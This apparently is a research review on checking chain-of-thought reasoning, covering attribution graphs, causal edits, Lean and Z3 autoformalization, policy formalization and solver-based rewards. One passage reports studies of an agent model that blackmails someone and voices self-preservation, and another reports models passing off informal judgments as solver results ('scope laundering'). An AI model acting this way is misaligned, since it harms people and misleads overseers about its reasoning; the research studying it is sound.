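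Activations can also help identify wrong steps. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of Llama 3.1 8B with components trained to do the same job using features that are easier to interpret. For each step, they built an attribution graph, which traces how the input and these features influence what the model writes. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the graphs of correct steps from those of incorrect ones.

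Given a random wrong step and a random correct step from synthetic arithmetic, the classifier gives the wrong one the higher error score 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best alternative method. On GSM8K, the figures were 70% and 63%. Catching 95% of the wrong steps would also mean flagging 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in GSM8K. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 57% on GSM8K, where guessing would give 50%, so the signs of an error differ from task to task.

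An intervention gave stronger evidence in one case. When asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly calculated 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied too early, writing 7 × 14 = 98. The researchers found an unusually active feature associated with multiplication and set it to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. This suggests that the feature helped cause the error.

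The classifier predicts whether a step is correct, not whether the final answer depends on it. The method also needs full access to the model, and Zhao and colleagues think it requires too much computation to be a practical verifier.

### Why an unchanged answer is hard to interpret

A chain often contains more than one argument for its answer. Suppose the sound chain continued with a check: "The chairs and the lamp together cost 105 dollars, which is over the budget." Changing "40 dollars remain" to "50 dollars remain" would leave this second argument intact, and the model could still answer no. The experimenter might conclude that the model had never used the 40, even though the model would have relied on that number without the check.

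Such redundancy is common. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) cut correct mathematical chains at the first point where the model could reach the answer, then removed steps for as long as it still could. On average, only about 18% to 31% of the steps left after the first cut were needed, depending on the model and the benchmark. The model may still have used the removed steps in the original chain. To detect a backup route, an experimenter has to change several steps together.

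Failed patches can be even less informative. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found that simple classifiers could read the carried digits in an addition problem from a model's activations. In 64 test pairs, patching those activations never produced the answer expected from a changed carry. The model may not use the information in that form, or Dalton may have patched the wrong place. A positive control helps detect this problem. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) first checked whether its method could change an answer at the point where the model writes it. The method failed on all 400 items, so the paper drew no conclusion from the main experiment.

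Edits to text, by contrast, can be too conspicuous. Macar and colleagues studied scenarios in which a model, acting as an agent, may blackmail someone. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into its reasoning. Sentences that were handwritten or borrowed from other chains of reasoning had little effect on how often the model blackmailed. The researchers then had the model write many continuations at the same point and chose ones with the desired meaning. These had much larger effects, in some cases preventing blackmail altogether. The model often ignored or quickly overrode the handwritten and borrowed sentences, so a test that used only those would have underestimated how much it depended on its reasoning.

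Deleting a step has a similar difficulty, because the model may write it again. *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports that when a model rewrites some kinds of sentences, such as calculations, it usually produces the same kind again. Macar and colleagues therefore kept regenerating the text until the deleted idea was absent from the whole chain. Removing statements about self-preservation took about one to four attempts and hardly changed the blackmail rate. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The statements about self-preservation therefore probably did not reflect the model's motive.

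All these results are also statistical, so a finding that 76.9% of patches succeed does not identify which steps in a new chain the model will use. Even for one chain, a model that samples its words at random may give different answers after the same edit. Macar and colleagues generated 100 continuations for each sentence in the blackmail scenarios, which is feasible in research but takes a lot of computation for a routine check.

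### Steps that matter and still mislead

An answer can depend on the written steps even when the steps leave out its real cause. Macar and colleagues studied 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as a professor's opinion, had led a model to a wrong answer. They took chains of thought that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied them, sentence by sentence, into prompts that contained no hint. The more of the chain they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The written steps therefore affected the answer, but the hint had already biased those steps through many small choices about which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in chains written with a hint.

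An answer can also depend on a false step. In the television problem, the inserted 20% led the model to calculate 6%, and in the lookup problems almost every successful text edit made the model follow a step that contradicted the facts in its prompt. The chain with the 70-dollar chairs could also be causally faithful, if the model relied on having 30 dollars left. An intervention does not test whether a step is true or follows from its premises, so it cannot replace a solver or a calculation.

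Making a model follow its steps more closely may make it more vulnerable to errors in them. Somov and colleagues trained two models to prefer answers that followed an edited step over answers that kept to the original question. For Qwen3 8B, F_Strong rose from 0.52 to 0.73 on chemistry grading and from 0.30 to 0.37 on code traces. On AVeriTeC it fell from 0.31 to 0.29, although accuracy rose from 63% to 92%. This model's accuracy did not fall on any of the four benchmarks. But the training would favor answering 14 for the trace with y = 7, even though the program returns 8, and the researchers did not test whether the trained models became worse at noticing their own mistakes.

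## Whether the formal version says what the step said

A solver or kernel checks only the formalization of a written step. If the formalization means something different from the step, a bad step can pass or a good one can fail, even when the solver or kernel makes no mistake.

### A dropped hypothesis and a changed quantifier

A calculus theorem that *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) uses as an example can be mistranslated in both ways. It says that a continuous function on a compact set has a largest value. (On the number line, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary points, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends.) Suppose a chain of thought states this theorem as a step. Mathematicians take for granted that the set contains at least one point, but a Lean statement has to include this hypothesis. If the translator omits it, the statement also covers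 the empty set, where a function has no values and so no largest one. The formal statement is then false, and the checker rejects a correct step.

A changed quantifier can have the opposite effect. A function f has a largest value on a set K if there is one point x whose value is at least as large as the value at every point y:

```
∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

If the translator swaps the quantifiers, the formula becomes:

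```
∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The swapped formula requires only that for each y there is some x with f(x) at least as large as f(y), which is always true because x can be y itself. Suppose a chain claims that f(x) = x has a largest value on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1. It doesn't, because for any number in that range there is a larger one that is still below 1. The correct formula is false, so no prover can prove it, but a prover would prove the swapped formula at once and the bad step would pass.

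*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often incorrect steps become provable when translated into Lean. A language model slightly edited 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems so that they no longer held. Eight translators put the original and edited steps into Lean, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 tried to prove each statement and its negation. If the Lean version of an edited step was provable, the translator had silently corrected the error.

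All four models trained specifically to write Lean statements often silently corrected invalid steps when translating them. Goedel, the best of the four at translating valid steps, also made the most such corrections. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did this far less often. Cornish and colleagues suspect that the specialized models learned to do it in training, which aims at correct Lean proofs. The corrections are harmless to someone who wants theorems to prove, but they can hide the errors a step checker is meant to find.

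In one case, the step concerned a number x with 3ˣ = 5, and the edit changed the correct value, 45, to 51. Kimina, a specialized model, declared x a real number in the original version but a natural number in the edited one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false conclusion followed vacuously.

These results are good evidence against the translators that did badly, because a panel of three language models judged 97.8% of the edits successful, and a weak prover can only make the problem look smaller. A good score is weaker evidence in a translator's favor, because a translator that wrote "0 = 0" for every valid step and "0 = 1" for every invalid one would score perfectly.

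Some checkers try to distinguish the two kinds of failure. *SymDiag* (2026) describes one that produces a critical restatement of each step alongside the formal translation, and flags the step if the restatement and the translation imply incompatible formal claims.

### The same words in a different logic

Even a literal translation can change whether a step counts as valid. If a shop's stock list doesn't mention rugs, most people conclude that the shop doesn't sell them. They assume that anything the available information doesn't establish is false, which is called the closed-world assumption. Lean and SMT solvers use classical logic, in which the list alone doesn't establish whether the shop sells rugs.

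In *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) used Lean to check 187 questions from their benchmark of rule puzzles. Lean's result matched 104 of the 105 "true" labels (99.0%) but only 30 of the 82 "false" ones (36.6%). The benchmark labels a claim false if it doesn't follow from the rules, whereas Lean needs a proof of the claim's negation. Lean matched none of the 20 "false" labels on puzzles where the researchers had deleted a rule that the conclusion depended on, because deleting a rule removes the argument for a claim without refuting it.

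Even the 36.6% overstates the agreement, because 18 of the 30 matches came from puzzles with an inserted contradiction, where a proof can be vacuous.

A better language model would not have helped, since a simple rule-based program did the translating. One solution is to add an axiom that makes a claim false if it can't be derived. Bao and colleagues instead use Lean only to confirm "true" answers and leave the "false" ones to a program that follows the benchmark's own convention. A general step checker has no such convention, so someone has to decide for each source whether to treat what it leaves out as false. If a contract lists the permitted uses of some data, a reader may reasonably treat the list as complete, but a medical record that doesn't mention an allergy does not show that the patient has none.

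### Translating there and back

Reversing a translation can test it when there is no correct version to compare it with. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) have a model turn a rule into a formula, turn the formula back into English without seeing the original rule, and then turn that English into a second formula. The rule passes if Z3 finds the two formulas equivalent.

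When a rule fails, a model judge decides which of the three translations went wrong first. The system repairs that one, redoes the later ones and tests again, up to three times. The experiments covered 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law. Between 45% and 67% of the rules passed at first, and 79% to 86% after repair.

To test whether passing the check was informative, the researchers used a small language model to compare each original rule with its English reconstruction. They counted a rule as drifted if the model classified the two texts as contradictory or unrelated.

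| Rules and translator | Rules that passed after repair | Drift among passing rules | Drift among failing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 128 of 150 | 9.4% | 13.6% |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 124 of 150 | 13.7% | 34.6% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 66 of 77 | 24.2% | 45.5% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 60 of 76 | 20.0% | 37.5% |

Drift was 1.4 to 2.5 times as common among rules that failed the test, so failing is some evidence of drift. But the percentages correspond to 23 drifted rules among the 75 that failed and 57 among the 378 that passed, so most of the drifted rules had passed. Some of the drift labels may be wrong, because the small model can misclassify clumsy wording as a change in meaning.

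The test is also known to miss errors that carry over into the English reconstruction. Suppose a rule forbids a buyer to overspend unless the manager agrees, and the first translation drops the exception. The English reconstruction and the second formula will lack it too, so the two formulas will agree even though both are wrong. VERGE's agreement test has a similar weakness.

Repair depends heavily on the diagnosis. GPT-5.2 identified the first translation as the faulty one in 83% of repair rounds on the traffic rules and 97% on the wildlife rules, largely because the prompt told it to examine that translation first. When Claude did the diagnosis and GPT-5.2 still did all the translating, the share of rules that passed rose to 91% for traffic and 95% for wildlife.

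### Testing what the formal statement implies

Mohammad and Sheikh look for errors by examining a statement's logical consequences. Two statements with the same meaning should imply the same things and follow from the same things. In their method, provability fingerprinting, a language model reads the original sentence and writes probes, statements that the sentence should or should not imply. The model translates the probes into Lean, which tests each one against the proposed formalization for up to 30 seconds. A mismatch suggests an error. To make the probes more sensitive, Mohammad and Sheikh also give the model a damaged copy of the sentence, for example one missing a hypothesis, and have it look for statements that follow from only one of the two versions.

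On a benchmark of just over 2,100 pairs of English and Lean statements, this method detected 89.6% of the mistranslations while wrongly flagging 3.0% of the correct translations. At the same rate of false alarms, a model judge detected 63.3%, back-translation 58.9%, and a test of whether Lean could prove the statement 41.2%. The method was weakest on errors in the types of objects, such as whole numbers in place of real numbers, detecting 66% of them.

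The researchers had planted these errors by fixed rules, and the probes looked for the same kinds of error, which probably helped. A test on 384 translations written by a language model is more convincing. Mohammad and Sheikh report that the method's agreement with experts was 0.77 and the model judge's was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.81.

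Comparing theorems in this way has a logical problem, however, because in classical logic any true statement implies any other. "2 + 2 = 4" implies Fermat's Last Theorem, for example. A prover with unlimited time could therefore prove the two versions of the calculus theorem equivalent, since both the correct version and the one with swapped quantifiers are provable. The method can distinguish them only because 30 seconds is often too short to prove a probe from scratch. Mohammad and Sheikh expect stronger provers to remove most of the false alarms, but stronger provers could also make true statements harder to tell apart. The round-trip test on Texas law avoids this problem because traffic rules are not theorems, and two rules are equivalent only if they permit and forbid the same things.

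In one of the paper's examples, the method accepted a translation that dropped a hypothesis. The original sentence is about groups, which are sets with an operation, such as addition, that can always be undone. It says that if a structure-preserving map between groups sends only the neutral element to the neutral element, it never sends two different elements to the same place. The translation replaced groups with monoids, in which the operation may be impossible to undo. The paper treats this change as a matter of convention, but the statement is false for monoids. One counterexample is a map from the whole numbers from 0 up, combined by addition, to the numbers 0 and 1, combined by taking the larger. It sends only 0 to 0 and every other number to 1, so 1 and 2 go to the same place.

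### Correcting a draft until a judge approves

*SAGE* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns competition problems into Lean statements. It revises each translation repeatedly instead of testing a finished one. Language models draft the statement in four stages. Lean then reports any errors that stop it from compiling, and a model judge lists conditions that are missing, wrong or unnecessary. Another model revises the draft, and the loop continues until the draft compiles and the judge approves it, or until the system reaches its limit on rounds.

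The researchers tested Sage on 300 problems without giving it the solutions. With four attempts per problem, Sage produced at least one acceptable statement for 73.3% of them, compared with 42.0% for Goedel-Formalizer-V2, a model trained for this task. An acceptable statement had to compile and be approved by a separate model judge in all four of its verdicts. Nearly all the problems ask for an unknown value, and a translator may add information by guessing the answer and writing it into the statement. Goedel did this in 56.2% of cases and Sage in 2.7%. The researchers checked Goedel's guesses against the real solutions and found that 70.7% were false.

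Sage's own judge is more generous than the outside one. The following figures come from runs in which Sage received the solutions and had one attempt at each problem:

| Feedback in the loop | Compiles and satisfies Sage's judge | Compiles and satisfies the outside judge |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's error messages only | 74.7% | 75.0% |
| Error messages and Sage's judge | 93.7% | 77.3% |

The judge's criticism raised the score on the judge's own test by 19 points but the outside score by only 2.3. A loop that runs until a judge approves will also stop on drafts the judge approves by mistake, so the final approval rate is poor evidence of fidelity. The criticism helped more when Sage had no solutions, raising the outside score from 42.7% to 50.3%. On 45 drafts chosen for their subtle errors, Sage's judge agreed with experts 71.1% of the time.

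Hirtz and colleagues also compared 91 of Sage's statements with versions that people had written. Lean confirmed that 70 pairs were equivalent, and in eight others the human version was at fault. Because any two theorems are logically equivalent, a language model screened the proofs for ones that simply proved both statements separately, and found one.

### Matching phrases to code

A single verdict on a translation doesn't show what to fix. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) released FaithAlign, a benchmark that instead tests whether a model can match each phrase of a mathematical statement to the Lean code that expresses it. Four experts linked phrases to code in 460 items and labelled each of the 4,982 links as faithful or not. If the code omits a required condition, the phrase for that condition is linked to no code.

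One item in ProofNet, an established benchmark, comes from a linear algebra textbook. The statement concerns a vector space V whose scalars, according to an earlier page of the book, may be real or complex numbers. The Lean version allowed only complex numbers. A reader who sees only the statement and the code cannot spot the error, which experts corrected in a later edition of the benchmark.

GPT-6 Astra did best of the eight models that Feng and colleagues tested. Its overall verdicts, inferred from its links, had a balanced accuracy of 93.1% (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful items). But it identified every defect in only 34.3% of the defective items, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. When it missed a phrase, it usually had not linked the phrase to anything, and so never judged it. A checker could therefore use such a model to reject bad translations,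 but a translation repaired on its advice may well contain another error.

For 146 further items, the researchers withheld the surrounding text. In 85 of these, the remaining text supported more than one reading, so the correct verdict was that the answer could not be determined. Astra identified only 28.2% of these cases. With the missing context restored, it judged both readings correctly in 96.9% of cases. Astra could interpret each reading when it was stated, but otherwise usually chose one without detecting the ambiguity.

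### What an underspecified contract does to a solver

Ordinary documents leave far more unstated than mathematics does. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues) examined this in confidentiality agreements. Each example pairs a passage from a real contract with a claim, and the task is to decide whether the passage entails the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.

The researchers first relabelled several hundred examples by strict logic, because the existing labels reflected how people read contracts. Seventy-one examples moved from "entailed" to "open", and only 14 moved the other way. In one example, the passage allows the recipient to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed", and the claim is that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. A lawyer might well accept this, but it follows only if the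 agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Even under strict rules the labels were hard to decide, and the two annotators agreed on 81% of them.

The study then compared three approaches. In the first, a model answers directly. In the second, the model translates the passage and the claim into logic, then states what a solver would conclude. In the third, the model also translates them, but the solver Z3 runs on the formulas.

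| Model | Answers directly | Reasons over the formulas | Z3 runs on the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Reasoning over the formulas was the most accurate approach for three of the five models, and it was more accurate than running the solver for all five. Part of this gap came from unusable programs rather than errors in logic. After three attempts at repair, 28.7% of Llama's programs and 23.6% of DeepSeek's were still unusable, though none of Claude's were.

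The kinds of error are more informative than the totals. Every model was less likely to call an open claim entailed when it used the solver than when it answered directly. For Claude, this error fell from 20.3% of all examples to 3.9%. But every model made the opposite error, calling an entailed claim open, more often with the solver, and for Llama it rose from 4.2% to 27.3%. This trade-off might be acceptable to someone who thinks accepting a bad step is worse than rejecting a good one.

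Models that reasoned over formulas were more accurate, but this does not show that their answers came from the formulas. In many cases, the model reported that a claim was entailed or contradicted when Z3 established neither from the formulas. Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering and found it in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen (28.6% if unusable programs are excluded). The models seem to have judged the text informally and presented the result as a formal one.

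When text is underspecified, the designer of a formal check must therefore decide whether the translator may add assumptions. Without them, the solver can neither prove nor refute many sensible claims, but if the translator adds them, the verdict depends on which ones it adds. In one example, a contract clause required each party to return materials on request, and the model added axioms about permissions and about obligations that outlast the contract. The same problem applies to *VeriCoT*, since most of the chains it passes need premises that a model has generated.

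Wang and colleagues suggest using the solver to find the smallest set of assumptions that would settle a claim, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. A system can also look for ambiguity before translating. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes one that first tests whether a requirement has a stable formalization, because a translator may otherwise choose one of several readings without flagging the choice. In one ambiguous requirement, an alarm must sound if a bolus (a single large dose) is active and the infused volume exceeds 400 mL. The volume could mean the current dose or everything infused since treatment began.

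### Formalizing the rules once

Supporters of formal checks reply that many of these problems go away when the rules are fixed. An airline's refund policy applies to thousands of conversations, so it is worth formalizing once and having people review the result. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, part of its Bedrock service for building AI applications, work this way. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes two stages. First, a language model turns a policy document into formal rules, with optional human guidance. Later, when a chatbot makes a statement, a model translates that statement and a solver tests it against the rules. According to *VERAFI* (2025), each rule pairs a formal expression with versions in ordinary language, which reviewers can read without knowing SMT-LIB.

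An and colleagues report a soundness above 99%, meaning the system very rarely certified an invalid statement as valid. It can achieve this by translating a statement several times and checking that the translations are equivalent. A system can have high soundness but low overall accuracy. Suppose 500 of 1,000 statements are invalid, and the system certifies 5 of those along with 45 valid ones. It has wrongly certified only 1% of the invalid statements, but 10% of its certificates are wrong, and it has failed to certify 455 valid statements. A customer would therefore also need to know how many valid statements the system certifies and what share of its certificates are correct. The result comes from Amazon's own benchmarks, so a company with a different policy would have to test the system on its own cases.

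Human review helps because people can correct a misreading before it affects thousands of verdicts. But the vocabulary for the Texas rules alone had almost 200 predicates, and Amrollahi and colleagues consider it impractical to check such formalizations by hand at scale. Explanations in ordinary language can also mislead reviewers. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) found that models could explain a policy consistently and still fail to reconstruct an equivalent one. A reviewer who reads only the explanation might approve a rule that grants too much access. The paper's tool therefore shows a model's simplified summary only if a formal comparison finds it close enough to the exact rule.

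A proof can cover part of the translation. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model turns a policy into a formal specification, then writes a checking program in Lean with a proof that the program matches the specification. The proof rules out errors in translating the specification into the program, but the model could still have mistranslated the policy into the specification.

A model also has to translate each new statement, and reviewing the rules does not check that translation. For a refund policy this may be manageable, because most statements use the same few concepts, such as dates, fares and payment methods. A chain of thought about a new scientific problem can introduce a new concept at every step, and no one can review those concepts in advance.

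### Guarantees and a decisive test

None of these remedies guarantees that a formula means what the step meant. A solver can prove two formulas equivalent, but comparing a formula with the sentence it translates relies on a person or a language model. *Position* (2026) argues that a system that uses a model to translate is still certified as long as a sound program such as Lean or Z3 makes the final decision, which is true of the formal statement. The paper's evidence is a score of 95.08% on miniF2F, but this benchmark supplies its problems already formalized, so the score does not test translation. A guarantee that needs no translation is possible only if the formal text is the authority, for example if an airline declares that its formal rules are the policy and the English version is a summary.

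How much confidence a passed check should add remains in dispute, but an experiment could measure it. Researchers would collect chains of thought that models wrote in ordinary use, on subjects such as mathematics, contracts and medicine. Before seeing any formulas, experts would label each step as following, not following or unsettled, using written conventions about how to interpret what a step leaves unsaid and which assumptions are allowed. The researchers would then run each checker on the same steps, with and without the remedies, and have a model judge the steps with the same computing budget.

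The most important result would be the share of bad steps each checker accepted when all were set to accept the same number of good ones. For every bad step a formal checker accepted, the experts would read the formula to find out whether the cause was a mistranslation, a different logic or an added assumption. Existing benchmarks supply only parts of this. FaithformBench contains reasoning steps, but a model inserted the errors. FaithAlign has detailed expert labels for statements and definitions rather than for steps in a model's reasoning. If the formal checkers accepted far fewer bad steps than the model judge, the translation would be worth its risks. If they accepted about as many, and mostly because of mistranslations, the solver would add little to the judgment of the model that wrote its formulas.

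## Whether valid steps bring right answers, and what training on the checks does

Even with perfect translation, people would disagree about how much valid steps help an AI system reach right answers. A valid chain from true premises cannot end in a wrong answer, but a model may ignore its written steps or stop before they settle the question. Supporters of checking can point to VeriCoT's high precision on ProofWriter and to LogicTrack's gains in average accuracy. The research group that proposed pairing language models with external plan checkers argues instead that intermediate text can improve answers without being valid or even about the problem.

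### Training on the search from another maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this with reasoning that needs no translation. They trained small models from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. Before giving the path, each model writes out a search in the style of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet examined. Each cell's score is the number of moves from the start plus a minimum estimate of the moves left. A* then closes the cell with the lowest score and adds its free neighbours to the list. Each operation is one line of the trace. For example, `create 2 3 c1 c2` adds the cell at position (2, 3), which is one move from the start and at least two from the goal.

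Because each line has an exact meaning, a program can replay the search. The researchers' validator rejects a trace that opens a wall, opens a cell not adjacent to the one just closed, or closes a cell that is not on the open list. It also rejects a trace that never reaches the goal or whose path differs from the model's answer. It does not check whether the path is the shortest.

Some models learned from 500,000 mazes with correct traces. For others, the researchers shuffled the traces, so that each maze had its own correct path but the search from a different maze. They did this for two kinds of training maze, one without loops and one with randomly placed walls. The "caves" in the table are open spaces carved out by a random walk, which neither model had seen in training.

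| Trained on | Tested on | Solved after correct traces | Solved after swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free mazes | The same kind | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Loop-free mazes | Loop-free mazes with long corridors | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Loop-free mazes | Caves | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | The same kind | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Caves | 62.1% | 95.4% |
| Random walls | Loop-free mazes | 40.8% | 45.8% |

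A model trained on loop-free mazes with paths but no traces solved 10.0% of new mazes of the same kind. Writing a trace therefore helped a lot, but the trace did not have to be about the right maze. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. Repeating the training on random-wall mazes from a different random starting point produced the same pattern.

They conclude that consistent training text matters more than meaningful text. In a smaller experiment, swapping some of the traces lowered accuracy, while swapping all of them brought it back up. The swapped models may also have led partly because they had learned to ignore their traces, so errors in the traces did not affect their answers. A correct trace can run to thousands of tokens, and any error in it hurts a model that relies on it. Between 31% and 36% of the traces from the correctly trained models contained text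 that the validator could not parse, compared with 4% to 10% for the swapped models.

### What a valid trace still predicts

The swapping experiment is about what to put in the training data. Valmeekam and colleagues also argue that a trace's validity doesn't reliably predict a right answer, because right answers often follow invalid traces. For the model trained and tested on random walls, 19% of right answers followed invalid traces.

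Someone using a checker needs to know how often a valid trace leads to a right answer. We can estimate from the published figures that, across five kinds of test maze, the model trained on random walls gave a correct path after about 97% of its valid traces and about 10% of its invalid ones. Part of this gap arises because the validator rejects any trace that disagrees with the answer. Still, a user who accepted only answers with valid traces would rarely have accepted a wrong one.

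The researchers then trained the model further with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. They rewarded the solution regardless of the trace. On random-wall mazes, the model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its right answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. By the same estimate, valid traces still almost always led to a correct path, but now about half of the invalid ones did too, so failing the check became much weaker evidence of a wrong answer. The model trained on loop-free mazes did not show this decline. After the same training, about 98% of its right answers on that kind of maze had valid traces.

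Validity also declined on harder problems. In another experiment, a model trained on searches of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, and 87.9% of those solutions had a valid trace. It solved 16.2% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and only 51.8% of those solutions had a valid trace.

The paper's appendix contains the best evidence against extending the swapping result to ordinary language models. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained on a large body of text, on searches written as English sentences. Correct traces led to higher scores than swapped ones on all five kinds of maze, including 99.3% against 76.6% on mazes with long corridors and 53.4% against 38.1% in caves. On four of the five kinds, swapped traces were worse than no traces. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with their main experiment,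 but the results suggest the opposite about whether validity matters. Qwen may already have been able to solve mazes, and the comparison covers only one model. But Qwen is much closer to the models people use than a small network trained only on mazes. The experiments show that intermediate text can help without being valid, but not that validity makes no difference.

### How SPRING classifies a step

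Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, expect good steps to improve answers, so their method, SPRING, rewards them during training. They argue against rewarding validity alone. In the shopping problem, "the buyer has 100 dollars" is valid every time a model writes it, so a model rewarded for each valid step could increase its reward without limit by repeating that sentence.

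SPRING works on logic puzzles. The model first translates the clues into formulas, then alternates between sentences of reasoning and formal steps that Z3 can check. Let D be the general rules of the puzzle, C the clues, and P the earlier formal steps that caused no contradiction. A new step is:

- **valid** if D and C together are consistent with it and entail it
- **tautological** if D alone entails it
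- **contradictory** if D, C, P and the step cannot all be true
- **novel** if it is valid but not tautological, D and P together do not entail it, and it is not equivalent to any one clue

One of the paper's puzzles has three houses in a row, each with one person, one pet and one drink. Two of its six clues are that Bob lives in the house with tea, and that the person in house 2 drinks tea. A model might write these steps in order:

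| Step | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Houses 1 and 2 have different residents | Tautological | The rules say so without any clues |
| House 2 has tea | Valid but not novel | It repeats a clue |
| Bob lives in house 2 | Novel | It combines two clues |
| Bob does not live in house 3 | Valid but not novel | It follows from the last step and the rules |
| Bob drinks coffee | Contradictory | He drinks tea |

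The novelty test has to leave out the clues, because the clues and the rules together entail every valid step. If the test included the clues, no valid step would count as new.

These definitions have a weakness when a puzzle has only one solution. The clues then determine the whole solution, so any true statement about it is valid. A model could open with "Alice drinks coffee" and receive credit for a novel step, although a person would need several deductions to reach it. SPRING checks that a step is true and new, but not that the model has shown how it follows. PRoSFI is stricter because it tests each step only against the premises cited in that step.

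### How much the solver adds

SPRING combines the solver's results with a reward for the answer:

```
base    = 0.15 × parsed + 0.10 × format + 0.60 × accuracy
process = 0.40 × novelty + 0.30 × consistency − 0.15 × contradiction
reward  = base + (0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy) × process
```

"Consistency" means the formal steps are compatible with the final answer. If the translated clues contradict one another, the model receives only the base reward.

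Ali and colleagues trained four models on 250 ZebraLogic puzzles and tested them on 700 others. The table shows the share of puzzles each model solved completely. "Answers only" is the better of two versions trained without reward for the steps.

| Model | Before training | Answers only | SPRING without novelty | SPRING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11.1% | 38.6% | 19.3% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 24.0% | 67.3% | 61.4% | 73.7% |
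| Phi-4-Reasoning | 7.1% | 49.0% | 53.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.4% | 70.9% | 69.4% | 77.9% |

The largest improvement over an untrained model is 49.71 points, for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, but training on answers alone improved that model by 43.28 points. The improvement over answers-only training is a fairer measure of the solver's contribution. It was 15.43 points for the smallest model and between 6 and 7 points for the other three. SPRING's scores varied by only about a point between runs, so these gains are probably real.

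Most of the benefit depends on the novelty reward. Without it, three of the four models did worse than with answers-only training, even though the solver still checked for consistency and contradictions. This supports the researchers' view that training must reward progress as well as penalize mistakes. They also argue against rewarding validity alone, but did not test it.

SPRING also improved the steps. On puzzles it got wrong, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote 0.46 contradictions per 100 steps when trained with SPRING, compared with 6.77 when trained without the novelty reward. Its successful solutions averaged 22 steps instead of 35. About half of those steps are sentences, leaving around 11 formal steps, and no more than five of these were novel on average in any of the four size categories. The trained model therefore still seems to have spent much of its reasoning on things it had already established.

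Valid steps did not guarantee a solution. In the puzzles this model got wrong, 99% of the formal steps that the solver could read were valid. Those attempts averaged only nine steps, so the model seems to have often answered before working out the whole solution. The problem was worst on the extra-large puzzles, where it solved 20% and averaged about two novel steps, compared with nearly five on the large ones. The validity figure is also limited because the solver checks steps against the model's own translation of the clues.

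### Letting the model read the solver's results

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, use solver results without rewarding them. Their model writes a step in prose and then a short program that tests it. An interpreter runs the program and adds the output to the text the model reads before continuing. This cycle can run for up to four rounds. The reward depends on the final answer and on form, such as length and the number of tool calls. A check therefore raises the reward only if it leads to a better answer.

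The researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on the same problems, one with formal checks and one with prose alone. After reinforcement learning, the version with checks averaged 51.9% on six benchmarks, and the prose version averaged 37.0%.

This comparison probably overstates the value of checking. The model with checks could also use its programs to calculate, which is a large advantage on mathematics problems. The prose version was also surprisingly weak, scoring 54.4% on MATH-500, compared with 60.2% for Qwen before any of this training. SimpleTIR, a model of the same size that other researchers trained to run Python on mathematics problems, averaged 49.4%. SimpleTIR did far better than the model with formal checks on AIME 2024 (41.0% against 20.8%) and far worse on the logic problems in KOR-Bench (37.0% against 51.0%). Formal checks may well have helped with logic, but the two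 models' overall averages differ by only 2.5 points.

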